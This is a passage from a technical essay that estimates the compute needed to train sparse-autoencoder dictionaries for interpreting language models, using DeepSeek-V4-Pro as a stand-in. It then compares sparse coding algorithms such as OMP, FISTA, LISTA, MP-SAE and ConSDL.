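Koriagin and colleagues came closer to a test by separating the number of distinct activations from the length of training. They stored a set of activations from the middle of Llama-3.1-8B and trained on it repeatedly, holding the total number of training tokens constant. In 96 runs, the explained variance rose as the stored set grew and then levelled off. In the longest runs, it levelled off at 20 to 40 million distinct activations for a dictionary of about 16,000 atoms, and at 160 to 320 million for one eight times as wide. For all four widths they tried, this point fell between 1,200 and 2,400 distinct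 activations per atom.

Repetition trains the atoms further on features already in the stored set, but it cannot add missing ones. If samples were independent, a feature that occurs with probability p would be absent from U samples with probability (1 − p)^U. With 160 million samples, a feature as rare as the village name would have a 20% chance of never appearing.

The study ran each setting only once, and its widest dictionary had about 131,000 atoms. Rare features also contribute so little to the total variance that explained variance may plateau before the dictionary has learned them. At the study's ratio of activations to atoms, a dictionary with 16 million atoms would need 20 to 40 billion distinct activations. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens at that width and still did not reach convergence, so a linear rule does not seem to overestimate the number needed.

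The compute budget depends heavily on how fast tokens grow with the number of atoms, m. Increasing m tenfold raises compute about 45-fold if tokens grow as m^0.65, and 100-fold if they grow in proportion to m. A result from classical theory, in which samples grow as m², seems to imply a 1,000-fold increase.

### What the classical theory requires

The guarantee for sparse coding described earlier, k < ½(1 + 1/μ), depends on the overlap μ between the two most similar atoms, which is called the coherence. The Welch bound, from 1974, limits how small μ can be:

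μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

This bound gives the earlier figure of about 24 active atoms for Gemma-2-2B, which applies to very wide dictionaries. For a dictionary of 16,384 atoms, the bound allows 26, so in the best case widening a dictionary barely weakens the guarantee.

One pair of nearly identical atoms is enough to reduce the guarantee to k = 1. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found that some Gemma Scope dictionaries had 10 to 100 atoms whose inner product with their nearest neighbour exceeded 0.97, which is close enough to have this effect. In the dictionary they checked, all of those neighbours were dead, so the pairs did no harm in practice. Valentin and colleagues call coherence a "blunt instrument" because it considers only the worst pair.

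The m² result comes from Jung, Eldar and Görtz (2015), in *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning*. They assumed that a true dictionary had generated T noisy samples, with every atom equally likely to be active, and asked how accurately any algorithm could recover it, even with unlimited computing time. In the notation used here, and leaving out terms that are negligible when d is large, their lower bound is

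total squared error ≥ m² / (1,600 × SNR × T),

where SNR is the strength of the signal divided by that of the noise. Valentin and colleagues take this to mean that the number of samples must grow with the square of the number of atoms.

That is correct if the total error has to stay fixed, but the total is the sum of the errors of all the atoms. With 16 million atoms and an SNR of 2, keeping the total at 1 requires at least 88 billion samples and an average squared error of 0.00000006 per atom, which is more precision than any interpretability researcher needs. If each atom may instead have a squared error of 0.01, which puts it within six degrees of its true direction, the total error can grow with m. One factor of m then cancels, and the bound falls to about 520,000 samples. For a fixed accuracy per atom, the bound implies only that T grows in proportion to m.

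The bound is also a minimum, and meeting it may not be enough. Jung and colleagues cite a guarantee that a good solution exists near the true dictionary once the number of samples is on the order of m³d. For 16,384 atoms in Gemma-2-2B, that is about 10¹⁶ samples if the unknown constant is 1. Koriagin and colleagues reached their plateau with 20 to 40 million samples, using the same number of atoms in a different model.

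Part of the gap arises because the theorems cover the worst case. The lower bound applies to the true dictionary that is hardest to recover, and the guarantee must hold for every dictionary that meets its conditions. The activations of a trained language model may be much easier than the worst case.

The theorems and the experiments also measure success differently. Jung and colleagues measured the distance between the learned atoms and the true ones, whereas scaling studies measure reconstruction error. A dictionary can reconstruct activations well with the wrong atoms, just as the point (3, 1) in the toy example had several codes with no error. Jung and colleagues mention an earlier analysis based on reconstruction, in which a number of samples proportional to m × d, again linear in the number of atoms, was sufficient. An exponent of 0.65 for reconstruction is therefore compatible with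 a higher one for recovery, and a team that stops training when the error levels off may have used too few tokens to find the right atoms. Nobody can check this directly for language models, because nobody has the true dictionary or knows whether one exists.

### New concepts or finer divisions of old ones

Extra atoms are worth the compute only if they represent something new. Often they divide a concept that a smaller dictionary already represented, which researchers call feature splitting. Among the Claude dictionaries, the one with 1 million atoms had one atom for San Francisco, the one with 4 million had two, and the one with 34 million had eleven. But the two larger dictionaries also had a group of atoms about earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest.

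Atoms split because the codes must be sparse. Bricken and colleagues found that an atom for base64, a way of writing data as plain text, split into separate atoms for digits, letters and other cases. A narrow dictionary may need a general base64 atom plus a second one to correct it for digits. A wider dictionary can have a single atom for base64 digits, which frees one of the k active atoms for something else. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that dictionary learning cannot avoid splitting concepts that form a hierarchy. If so, splitting is not evidence that the language model lacks the general concept.

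In 2025, Leask and colleagues measured how common this is. When a dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the atoms in the larger one represent new concepts, according to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). If all the old concepts survive, doubling m increases the number of concepts by two-thirds and takes about four times the compute when tokens grow in proportion to atoms. Wider dictionaries also suffer more from absorption, in which a general atom stops responding to some of its own cases because a more specific atom has taken them over. A researcher who relies on the general atom will miss those cases.

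Some features may be continuous, with values spread along a curve or surface called a manifold, as the days of the week might lie around a circle. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as more atoms each covered a shorter arc. A large dictionary could therefore use its atoms to cover common manifolds more finely instead of finding rare features.

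In this model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and the loss on a manifold covered by n atoms is proportional to 1/n^β. If β is larger than α, the number of features learned grows in proportion to the total number of atoms, m. If β is smaller, it grows only as m^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many atoms yield only five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million atoms learned only 3 million features.

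Nobody knows α or β for a real language model. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, which is in the harmful range. They also tested what they consider a more realistic case, in which the points varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could be weakly or strongly present. In that case, the loss stopped improving after about two atoms per dimension. The Gemma Scope dictionaries also had few of the near-duplicate atoms that fine coverage would produce. Both findings suggest that real dictionaries avoid the extreme case, but Zaher and colleagues found that extra atoms help least in the layers whose activations curve most, so it remains possible.

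## A layer-by-layer estimate for a frontier model

Training a dictionary as wide as OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary for every layer of Gemma 2 9B would take nearly three times as much compute as Google used to train the model. That ratio does not apply directly to a frontier model, which has wider activations and usually many more training tokens. Estimating the ratio for a frontier model requires its layer count, its activation width, the number of parameters it uses per token, and the number of tokens in its pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from general text.

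### A stand-in with published figures

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish these figures for their best models. Templeton and colleagues withheld even the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and left the units off some of their plots. The best substitute is a large open-weight model whose developer has described it in detail.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives 61 layers, a width of 7,168 and 33 trillion pretraining tokens. At six FLOPs per active parameter per token, pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. This estimate leaves out later training stages, in which DeepSeek trained separate specialist models and merged them into one, so the total is higher.

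Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight release as of July 2026, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (104 billion active), 93 layers, and the same width of 7,168. The card does not give the number of pretraining tokens, so Kimi K3 can serve only as a partial check.

Both models modify the simple residual stream described earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro carries four parallel streams of 7,168 numbers each and mixes them into a single vector of the same size as input to each layer. The estimate below assumes one dictionary per layer, trained on that mixed vector. A dictionary for all four streams together would have d = 28,672 and take four times the compute. In Kimi K3, layers can also read the residual streams of earlier layers directly, so a dictionary at one layer may miss part of what the next layer uses.

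### The ratio of dictionary compute to pretraining compute

With one dictionary per layer, training takes 12 × L × T × m × d FLOPs. Let x be the expansion factor, m/d. Replacing m with xd gives 12Ld²xT.

The model's own training has a similar form. A standard transformer layer has about 12d² weights: four d × d matrices in attention, and two matrices in the MLP that connect d numbers to 4d numbers and back. L layers have 12Ld² weights, and training them on P tokens at six FLOPs per weight takes 72Ld²P FLOPs. Dividing one by the other gives

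dictionary compute / pretraining compute = (x / 6) × (T / P).

A dictionary has 2dm weights, or 2xd², which is x/6 times as many as the layer it describes. Each weight takes six FLOPs per token in both cases, so the ratio of dictionary compute to layer compute depends only on x and the number of tokens each is trained on. The number of layers does not affect this ratio, because each extra layer of the model adds one more dictionary. If the number of atoms stays fixed, doubling d doubles the compute for the dictionaries but quadruples the compute for the model.

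The token ratio is easy to overlook. In *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, Burget (2024) reasoned that if dictionaries expand a model 32-fold, training them would naively take 32 times the compute used to train the model. Burget noted one flaw in this reasoning, that the dictionaries expand the residual stream and not the model's weights, which accounts for the division by six. The difference in training tokens is a larger correction. With an expansion factor of 32, training the dictionaries on 40 billion tokens and the model on 33 trillion gives a compute ratio of 0.6%.

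The approximation of 12d² weights per layer can be inaccurate for a real model. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it gives 37.6 billion active parameters instead of the actual 49 billion, which overstates the relative compute by 30%. The figures below use the actual number.

### Three widths of dictionary

The smallest suite in this estimate has about 1 million atoms per layer and 16 billion training tokens, like the widest dictionaries in Gemma Scope. The middle suite matches OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary at every layer, with 16 million atoms and 40 billion tokens. The largest has a billion atoms per layer, far more than any published dictionary. If training tokens grow as m^0.65, where m is the number of atoms per layer and 0.65 is the exponent Gao and colleagues measured on GPT-4, the largest suite needs about 600 billion tokens. The exact atom counts are 2²⁰, 2²⁴ and 2³⁰.

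| | 1 million atoms | 16 million atoms | 1 billion atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 16 billion | 40 billion | 600 billion |
| Expansion factor | 146 | 2,341 | 150,000 |
| Dictionary weights, all 61 layers | 0.9 trillion | 15 trillion | 940 trillion |
| Training compute, FLOPs | 8.8 × 10²² | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Relative to pretraining | 0.9% | 36% | 350 times |

The million-atom suite takes about one and a half times the compute of Gemma Scope, so a large laboratory has already done something comparable. Training even one layer's billion-atom dictionary is infeasible, because it would take 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, nearly six times the compute used to pretrain the whole model. These totals exclude running DeepSeek-V4-Pro to produce the activations, which takes 98 billion FLOPs per token. This adds less than 2% to the million-atom suite if one run supplies all 61 dictionaries.

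For Kimi K3, which has 93 layers of the same width, every compute figure in the table would be about 1.5 times as high. If Moonshot also pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, the first two suites would take 0.7% and 26% of the pretraining compute, and the third would take 250 times the pretraining compute. These ratios are lower because Kimi K3 has more active parameters per layer.

Going from a million atoms to a billion multiplies the compute by 38,000 but, according to the GPT-4 formula, lowers the reconstruction error by less than a third. Including rare concepts is a stronger reason to want a billion atoms.

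### GPU-hours and dollars

An NVIDIA H100, still a common GPU for this kind of work, can perform about 990 trillion FLOPs per second in 16-bit arithmetic. This estimate assumes that training reaches 40% of that rate, somewhat less than the half that DeepMind reached on its own chips. At 40%, one GPU performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per hour.

In mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals put the H100 at $2.74 per hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price the compute comes to:

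| | GPU-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million atoms per layer | 62,000 | $170,000 |
| 16 million atoms per layer | 2.5 million | $6.8 million |
| 1 billion atoms per layer | 2.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.8 million | $19 million |

With 1,000 GPUs, the million-atom suite would take under three days and the 16-million-atom suite about three and a half months. The billion-atom suite would take 2.7 years on 100,000 GPUs.

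Prices vary too much for the dollar figures to be more than a guide. EconoTimes also reported a median advertised rate of $3.53 an hour for the H100 in the same week. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a November 2026 median of $1.60 an hour for a group of GPUs that includes the H100 and cheaper models such as the A100. At these rates, the 16-million-atom suite would cost between $4 million and $8.7 million. At $2.74 an hour, a dollar buys only about a third as much compute as in the six-SAE experiment on Gemma 2 2B, so Gemma Scope would cost about $115,000 rather than the tens of thousands estimated earlier.

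The 40% assumption is least reliable for the billion-atom suite. A dictionary of that width has 15 trillion weights for one layer, almost ten times as many as the entire model. Just holding them in 16-bit form would take nearly 400 H100s, and the GPUs would spend part of their time exchanging data instead of calculating. None of these figures includes failed runs, storage or staff.

### How the totals change with the plan

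One dictionary per layer is a minimal plan. The next table shows how the total compute, as a multiple of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining compute, changes with choices such as DeepMind's three sites per layer and five sparsity levels.

| Change to the plan | Compute multiplied by | 1 million atoms | 16 million atoms | 1 billion atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.009 | 0.36 | 350 |
| Three sites per layer | 3 | 0.027 | 1.1 | 1,000 |
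| Five sparsity settings | 5 | 0.045 | 1.8 | 1,700 |
| Three sites and five settings | 15 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 5,200 |
| All four residual streams together | 4 | 0.036 | 1.5 | 1,400 |
| A tenth of the atoms, or of the tokens | 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.036 | 35 |
| Ten times the atoms, or the tokens | 10 | 0.09 | 3.6 | 3,500 |
| Ten times the atoms, tokens growing as m^0.65 | 45 | 0.41 | 16 | 15,000 |
| Ten times the atoms and ten times the tokens | 100 | 0.91 | 36 | 35,000 |

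In every row, the million-atom suite takes less compute than pretraining, and the billion-atom suite takes far more. The 16-million-atom suite takes about a third of the pretraining compute as a single set of dictionaries, but more than five times the pretraining compute with DeepMind's sites and sparsity settings.

Much of the uncertainty about the billion-atom suite comes from its token count, because the exponent of 0.65 may not hold at that width. If the number of tokens has to grow in proportion to the number of atoms, the suite needs 2.6 trillion tokens, and its compute rises from 350 to about 1,500 times that of pretraining. That is 8% of the tokens DeepSeek used to train the model itself, so a laboratory would run out of compute long before it ran out of text.

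### What the laboratories said in 2024

Both Anthropic and OpenAI warned in 2024 that they could not find all of a model's features. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that their dictionaries were orders of magnitude short of all the features, even in the one layer they studied. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model, and that "this won't be tenable" without significantly more efficient algorithms. In its public announcement, Anthropic called finding a full set of features "cost-prohibitive".

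The DeepSeek figures support this. With tokens growing as m^0.65, training one dictionary per layer takes as much compute as pretraining once each dictionary has about 31 million atoms. Anthropic's largest dictionary, at 34 million, is slightly past that point, and training one that size for each of the 61 layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take 1.1 times the pretraining compute. If each dictionary needs ten times as many atoms, the multiple rises to about 50, and if it needs a hundred times as many, to about 2,300. This arithmetic cannot establish whether 34 million atoms is too few, or by how much. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has, and they doubted whether "all the features" was the right way to think about the problem.

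According to OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model may take billions or trillions of features. OpenAI did not specify whether this means features per layer or in the whole model, and the compute required depends heavily on which it is. A billion atoms in the whole model, split into 61 dictionaries of about 16 million each, would take about a third of the pretraining compute. A billion in each layer would take 350 times the pretraining compute. At the high end, the distinction doesn't matter in practice, because even a trillion atoms shared among the 61 layers would take about 31,000 times the pretraining compute.

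The residual stream also carries much of its content forward from one layer to the next, so sixty-one separate dictionaries would learn many of the same concepts. A billion atoms would therefore cover far fewer than a billion different concepts.

### Does the relative cost rise with model size?

Sharkey and colleagues, in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), left open whether the cost of dictionaries grows faster or slower than the cost of the model as models get larger. They expected dictionaries to be relatively expensive because a dictionary usually has more parameters than the layer it describes. They noted that nobody had publicly tried to cover every vector space in a model, meaning every place where its activations could be decomposed.

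As with Gemma Scope, parameter counts alone are a poor guide to training compute. The million-atom dictionaries for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would each have about 19 times the active parameters of an average layer, but training them would take less than 1% of the pretraining compute.

DeepSeek's last two generations show how the ratio of dictionary compute to pretraining compute can fall. *DeepSeek V4*, an independent page of technical notes, points out that V4-Pro has the same number of layers and the same width as its predecessor, V3. It grew from 671 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters entirely through more and wider experts. A dictionary suite of a given size therefore takes the same compute for either model. But V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to Kili Technology, a company that supplies training data. Its pretraining took about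 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, a third of V4-Pro's. The three suites would have taken 2.7%, 107% and about 1,000 times V3's pretraining compute, compared with 0.9%, 36% and 350 times V4-Pro's.

This comparison holds the number of atoms fixed, but a more capable model probably has more features to find. With tokens growing as m^0.65, V4-Pro's dictionaries could have 1.9 times as many atoms as V3's before their relative compute exceeded V3's. By the GPT-4 formula, that increase reduces the part of the error that depends on width by only about 10%. If the larger model's activations are even slightly harder to reconstruct, keeping the error constant would require enough extra atoms to cancel the saving.

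Gao and colleagues found that larger models need more atoms to reach the same error, which suggests that the relative cost rises with model size if quality is held constant. If the number of atoms is fixed instead, the relative cost falls as developers train on more tokens. Whether the relative cost rises or falls therefore depends mostly on how the number of features grows with the model, which no one has measured.

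### What "affordable" could mean

The million-atom suite is affordable now, at $170,000 for a single set. Even with three sites and five sparsity settings, it would cost about $2.5 million, or 14% of the pretraining compute. But it would produce only a partial map that omits most rare concepts.

The 16-million-atom suite, which would put the widest dictionary that OpenAI has described on every layer, is the most useful meaning of the word for a frontier laboratory. It is possible at 36% of pretraining, but few laboratories would spend that much on each new model for a method whose benefits are still uncertain. A developer might accept 1% as routine, which would take a 36-fold reduction, or about 540-fold with DeepMind's sites and settings.

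A billion atoms per layer is impractical under every plan in the table. The suite's compute would have to fall 350-fold to match that of pretraining, and 35,000-fold to reach 1% of it.

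## Finding the active atoms for each sample

The estimates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro assume standard SAEs, which find a token's active atoms in one encoder pass of 2dm FLOPs. For each sample, classical sparse coding algorithms pick some atoms, check what remains unexplained, and revise the code. This takes more compute per token, but it could still reduce total compute if better codes let a team use fewer atoms or training tokens.

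### Greedy pursuit

Matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang introduced in 1993, builds a code one atom at a time. It keeps track of the residual, the part of the signal that the code does not yet explain, and repeats these steps:

1. Take the inner product of the residual with every atom.
2. Add the atom with the largest inner product (ignoring signs) to the code, with that inner product as its weight.
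3. Subtract the atom's contribution from the residual.

The inner products of the point (2, 4) with the toy dictionary's atoms a₁, a₂ and a₃ are 2, 4 and 4.4. The algorithm takes a₃ with a weight of 4.4, which leaves a residual of (−0.64, 0.48). The residual's inner products with the atoms are −0.64, 0.48 and 0, so the algorithm next takes a₁ with a weight of −0.64. The code, 4.4a₃ − 0.64a₁, has a squared error of 0.23. The toy TopK encoder described earlier counts the overlap between a₂ and a₃ twice, so it would return 4a₂ + 4.4a₃, with a squared error of 12.8.

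Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) also refits the weights of all the chosen atoms by least squares each time it adds one. In the example, this changes 4.4a₃ − 0.64a₁ to 5a₃ − a₁, which is exact. OMP does unusually well here because almost any two atoms can reconstruct every point in a plane, but refitting a given set of atoms never increases the error. Without refitting, matching pursuit may have to return to an atom it has already used. *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning for Image Analysis* (Bach, Mairal and colleagues, 2010) gives a three-dimensional example in which the third step of matching pursuit only lowers the weight of the first atom from 0.75 to 0.65. OMP gives that atom a weight of 0.63 after two steps.

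Both algorithms compare the residual with every atom at every step, so choosing k atoms takes 2dmk FLOPs, as much as k encoder passes. The least-squares refits involve only the chosen atoms and add little compute.

### Precomputing the overlaps between atoms

Most of these comparisons are redundant. Subtracting a weighted atom from the residual changes every other atom's inner product with the residual by the weight times the overlap between the two atoms. A program can compute the overlaps between all pairs of atoms in advance, store them in an m × m table (the Gram matrix DᵀD), and use the table to update the inner products without returning to the d-dimensional vectors. Rubinstein and colleagues named this version Batch-OMP in 2008. Coding one signal takes about 2dm + mk² FLOPs, which matches the growth rate that Bach and colleagues give.

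| FLOPs per signal | Image patch (d = 64, m = 256, k = 10) | Gemma-2-2B activation (d = 2,304, m = 16,384, k = 32) |
|---|---|---|
| OMP, comparing with every atom at each step | 330,000 | 2.4 billion |
| OMP with a precomputed Gram matrix | 58,000 | 92 million |
| One SAE encoder pass | 33,000 | 75 million |

In 2010, Bach and colleagues used such methods to code 230,000 patches of this size per second on an eight-core computer. For the Gemma dictionary, OMP with a Gram matrix takes only about a fifth more compute than an encoder pass. If this held in general, accurate sparse coding would add little compute.

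But the table takes about 2dm² FLOPs to compute and becomes outdated whenever the dictionary changes, which happens after every batch in SAE training. With DeepMind's batches of 4,096 tokens, recomputing the table for 16,384 atoms would add the compute of four encoder passes per token. For 131,072 atoms it would add 32 passes, as much as running OMP with k = 32 and no table. Storage also grows with m². In 16-bit numbers, the table takes 34 gigabytes for 131,072 atoms and 560 terabytes for 16 million. Batch-OMP therefore suits small dictionaries, as well as methods such as K-SVD that code the whole training set before changing any atoms.

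### The convex route

Greedy methods never reconsider which atoms they have chosen. The main alternative replaces the limit on the number of active atoms with a penalty on the sum of their weights, ignoring signs. This is the L1 penalty, the one that the SAEs of 2023 used. The code z for a signal y is then the solution of

min ½‖y − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the weights' magnitudes. This problem is convex, so an algorithm that keeps reducing the objective cannot get stuck in a poor solution.

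The iterative soft-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) starts from z = 0 and repeats

z ← soft(z + ηDᵀ(y − Dz)).

The term Dᵀ(y − Dz) contains the inner products of the residual with all the atoms. Matching pursuit also uses these inner products, but ISTA adjusts every weight at once. The step size η is one divided by the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. The soft function moves each weight towards zero by ηλ, and sets it to zero if it would otherwise change sign.

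For the toy dictionary, η is 0.5. With λ = 0.5, the first iteration on (3, 4) gives weights of 1.25, 1.75 and 2.25, so all three atoms are active. The solution is 4.5a₃, but ISTA takes more than 40 iterations to reduce the other two weights to zero. The weight is 4.5 rather than 5 because the penalty also shrinks the weights of the correct atoms.

In 2009 Beck and Teboulle published FISTA, an accelerated form of ISTA. It takes each step from a point slightly beyond the latest code, in the direction the code has just moved. After n iterations, the upper bound on the gap between the objective and its best value is proportional to 1/n², compared with 1/n for ISTA. Each iteration needs barely more computation than in ISTA, taking 4dm FLOPs for one multiplication by D and one by its transpose. Unlike matching pursuit, FISTA can add or remove many atoms at once, so the number of iterations does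 not have to grow with k.

### From many iterations to one

Even 30 iterations per signal were too slow for some uses. In 2010 Gregor and LeCun proposed learned ISTA (LISTA), which trains a network to imitate the algorithm. It relies on the fact that an ISTA step can be rearranged as

z ← soft(Sz + Wy), with S = I − ηDᵀD and W = ηDᵀ.

This has the form of a neural network layer. Gregor and LeCun fixed the number of layers at a few and trained S, W and the thresholds so that the output matched the codes from a full solver. Because the network only has to work on typical data, a few learned layers can approximate the result of many ordinary iterations.

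A standard SAE encoder is nearly the same network with a single layer. When z starts at zero, the term Sz vanishes, leaving soft(Wy), a matrix product followed by a threshold. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the common SAE types this way. An L1 penalty with non-negative weights leads to the ReLU encoder, a penalty on the number of active atoms to JumpReLU, and a hard limit of k atoms to TopK. Unlike LISTA, an SAE learns its dictionary along with its encoder and is not trained to reproduce a solver's codes.

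An encoder that stops after one iteration does not use S. The off-diagonal entries of S contain the overlaps between atoms, and in later iterations they lower an atom's score when other active atoms already account for the same part of the signal. Statisticians call this explaining away. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* with a wet lawn, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, although the lawn is no different. A one-pass encoder scores rain and the sprinkler separately.

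The derivation also suggests a change that adds almost no compute. The usual SAE types allow only non-negative weights, so two opposite concepts need two atoms. Zhu and colleagues' AbsTopK keeps the k scores that are largest in magnitude, whatever their sign. In one example, a single atom has a positive weight for "man" and a negative one for "woman". If many concepts came in such pairs, a dictionary could need as few as half the atoms. AbsTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK in their tests on four language models. But in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026), it did slightly worse on the small model Pythia-160M, with an error of 0.177 compared with TopK's 0.166.

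### The amortisation gap

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a one-pass encoder cannot always find the right code, even when that code is recoverable. They call the difference between the encoder's best code and the optimal code the "amortisation gap", because a shared encoder amortises, or spreads, the work of sparse coding over all inputs.

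Suppose a ReLU encoder recovers every code that has one or two active atoms. The first atom's score must then be 1 whether the input is a₁ alone or a₁ + a₂. Scores add linearly, so a₂ must contribute exactly zero to the first atom's score, and so must every other atom. The encoder's first row is therefore orthogonal to every atom except a₁, and the same holds for every other row and its own atom. But d dimensions allow at most d such pairs of rows and atoms, and the dictionary has more than d atoms, so no such encoder exists.

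The theorem is about exact recovery of every possible sparse code. O'Neill and colleagues note that earlier results showing one-pass encoders succeeding assume random codes and accept a small chance of error. Vafaii and colleagues proved a related limit for ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, but it does not cover TopK, because whether a TopK atom is active depends on all the other scores. TopK still makes mistakes in the toy examples, so the practical question is how large the gap is.

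In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured this gap on artificial data. They trained TopK SAEs on 768-dimensional signals with about 60 active atoms each, then kept the learned dictionary and replaced the encoder's codes with codes from FISTA. With 3,072 atoms, the average correlation between the codes and the true ones rose from 0.86 to 0.95, and the explained variance rose from 81% to 92%. With 12,288 atoms, the SAE had failed to learn the true dictionary, and the correlation stayed at 0.02. Better inference after training can therefore improve the codes, but it has to be part of training to affect the dictionary.

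O'Neill and colleagues also compared encoders on real activations, using one layer of GPT-2, 406 million tokens and 16,896 atoms. They had GPT-4o describe 500 atoms from each dictionary and use the descriptions to predict where the atoms would be active. The median score was about 0.6 for both a standard SAE and sparse coding with 100 iterations per batch, and 0.83 for an SAE whose encoder had an extra hidden layer. The extra layer gave that SAE about six times as many weights as the standard one, so by the usual rule it took about six times the compute to train. O'Neill and colleagues could not explain why the larger SAE did so much better, and they had not tuned sparse coding for this scale. Still, the result weakens the worry of Bricken and colleagues that a stronger encoder would find atoms that mean nothing to the model.

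### Putting the iterations back

Several groups have since gone back to using iterative sparse coding in dictionary training. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduced the matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE), whose encoder runs matching pursuit for a fixed number of steps, with gradients computed through all of them during training. Each step fits what the previous steps left unexplained, so the encoder can select a general concept and then a more specific one within it. On artificial data with this kind of hierarchy, MP-SAE preserved the hierarchy better than standard SAEs. Users can also choose the number of active atoms after training, and each additional atom reduces the reconstruction error.

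The results on language models are less encouraging. Choi and colleagues tested how well single atoms could classify text in 113 tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. MP-SAE scored 0.67 on both GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, while TopK scored 0.75 on GPT-2 and 0.72 on Pythia-160M. Vafaii and colleagues cite a similar test by David Chanin on Gemma-2-2B. MP-SAEs reconstructed activations better in that test, but they did worse at classification and took much longer to train. Chanin advised against them as a first choice for practical work.

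Nelson and colleagues gave an SAE a LISTA-style encoder with five learned iterations. On artificial data, it reduced the error from 0.318 to 0.001 and learned nearly the same dictionary in every run. On Pythia-160M, its error of 0.148 was again the lowest of their four designs, but its dictionaries varied more between runs than those of the one-step version. The researchers attribute this variation to training difficulties. The matrix S is as large as a Gram matrix, so this form of LISTA has the same storage problem as Batch-OMP when the dictionary is wide.

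Another option is to remove the encoder. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference in a Flash!*, found that training an encoder and a dictionary together was unstable when only a few atoms could be active. So they found the codes with a form of matching pursuit and trained only the dictionary, which halves the number of weights. They trained 32,768 atoms for each layer and each of two kinds of vector in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. By the formula, choosing 16 atoms per vector takes 32dm FLOPs, almost three times what a whole SAE training step takes without sparse kernels. They found that refitting the chosen atoms' weights, as OMP does, made little difference to accuracy. They wanted to compress the stored keys and values that attention uses, and the compressed models performed almost as well as the originals on long texts. They did not examine whether the atoms had any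 meaning, so the work shows only that the method can run on models of this size.

Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), which Choi and colleagues published in October 2026, also has no encoder, but its goal is interpretability. SAEs that start from different random seeds often learn different atoms, which makes it doubtful that the atoms reflect the model. For each token, ConSDL runs 30 iterations of FISTA and then five steps that refit the weights of the active atoms without the L1 penalty, to undo the shrinkage it causes. It then updates the dictionary with an extra penalty on pairs of very similar atoms that are active together.

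Choi and colleagues compared its cost with other methods on an NVIDIA H100. These are the figures for Pythia-160M with 12,288 atoms, 128 of them active:

| | Training FLOPs per token | Training time per token | Coding time per token after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 113 million | 1.05 microseconds | 0.37 microseconds |
| MP-SAE, 10 steps in training | 1.15 billion | 7.14 microseconds | 31.06 microseconds |
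| ConSDL | 1.40 billion | 10.45 microseconds | 8.22 microseconds |

TopK takes exactly 12dm FLOPs. ConSDL takes twelve times as many FLOPs as TopK and ten times as long. On average across the settings tested, FISTA accounts for about 69% of ConSDL's training time and refitting for another 16%. After training, MP-SAE is the slowest method because it takes one step for each of the 128 active atoms.

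Across two vision models and two language models, matched atoms from different ConSDL runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.84. That is 17.6% higher than the average of six SAE types, but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. The improvement over the best SAE type was larger for the codes, whose correlation between runs was 13.3% higher. ConSDL did about as well as TopK at classifying text with single atoms.

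Accurate inference alone did not produce these results. When Choi and colleagues left out both the refitting and the similarity penalty on Pythia-160M, 9,767 of the 12,288 atoms died and the average similarity between runs was 0.29. Refitting kept atoms from dying and raised the similarity to 0.84, but it left about 3,200 near-duplicate atoms, which the similarity penalty removed. All four models have activations with only 768 dimensions, and Choi and colleagues say they do not know whether the results carry over to models with billions of parameters.

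### Whether better codes pay for themselves

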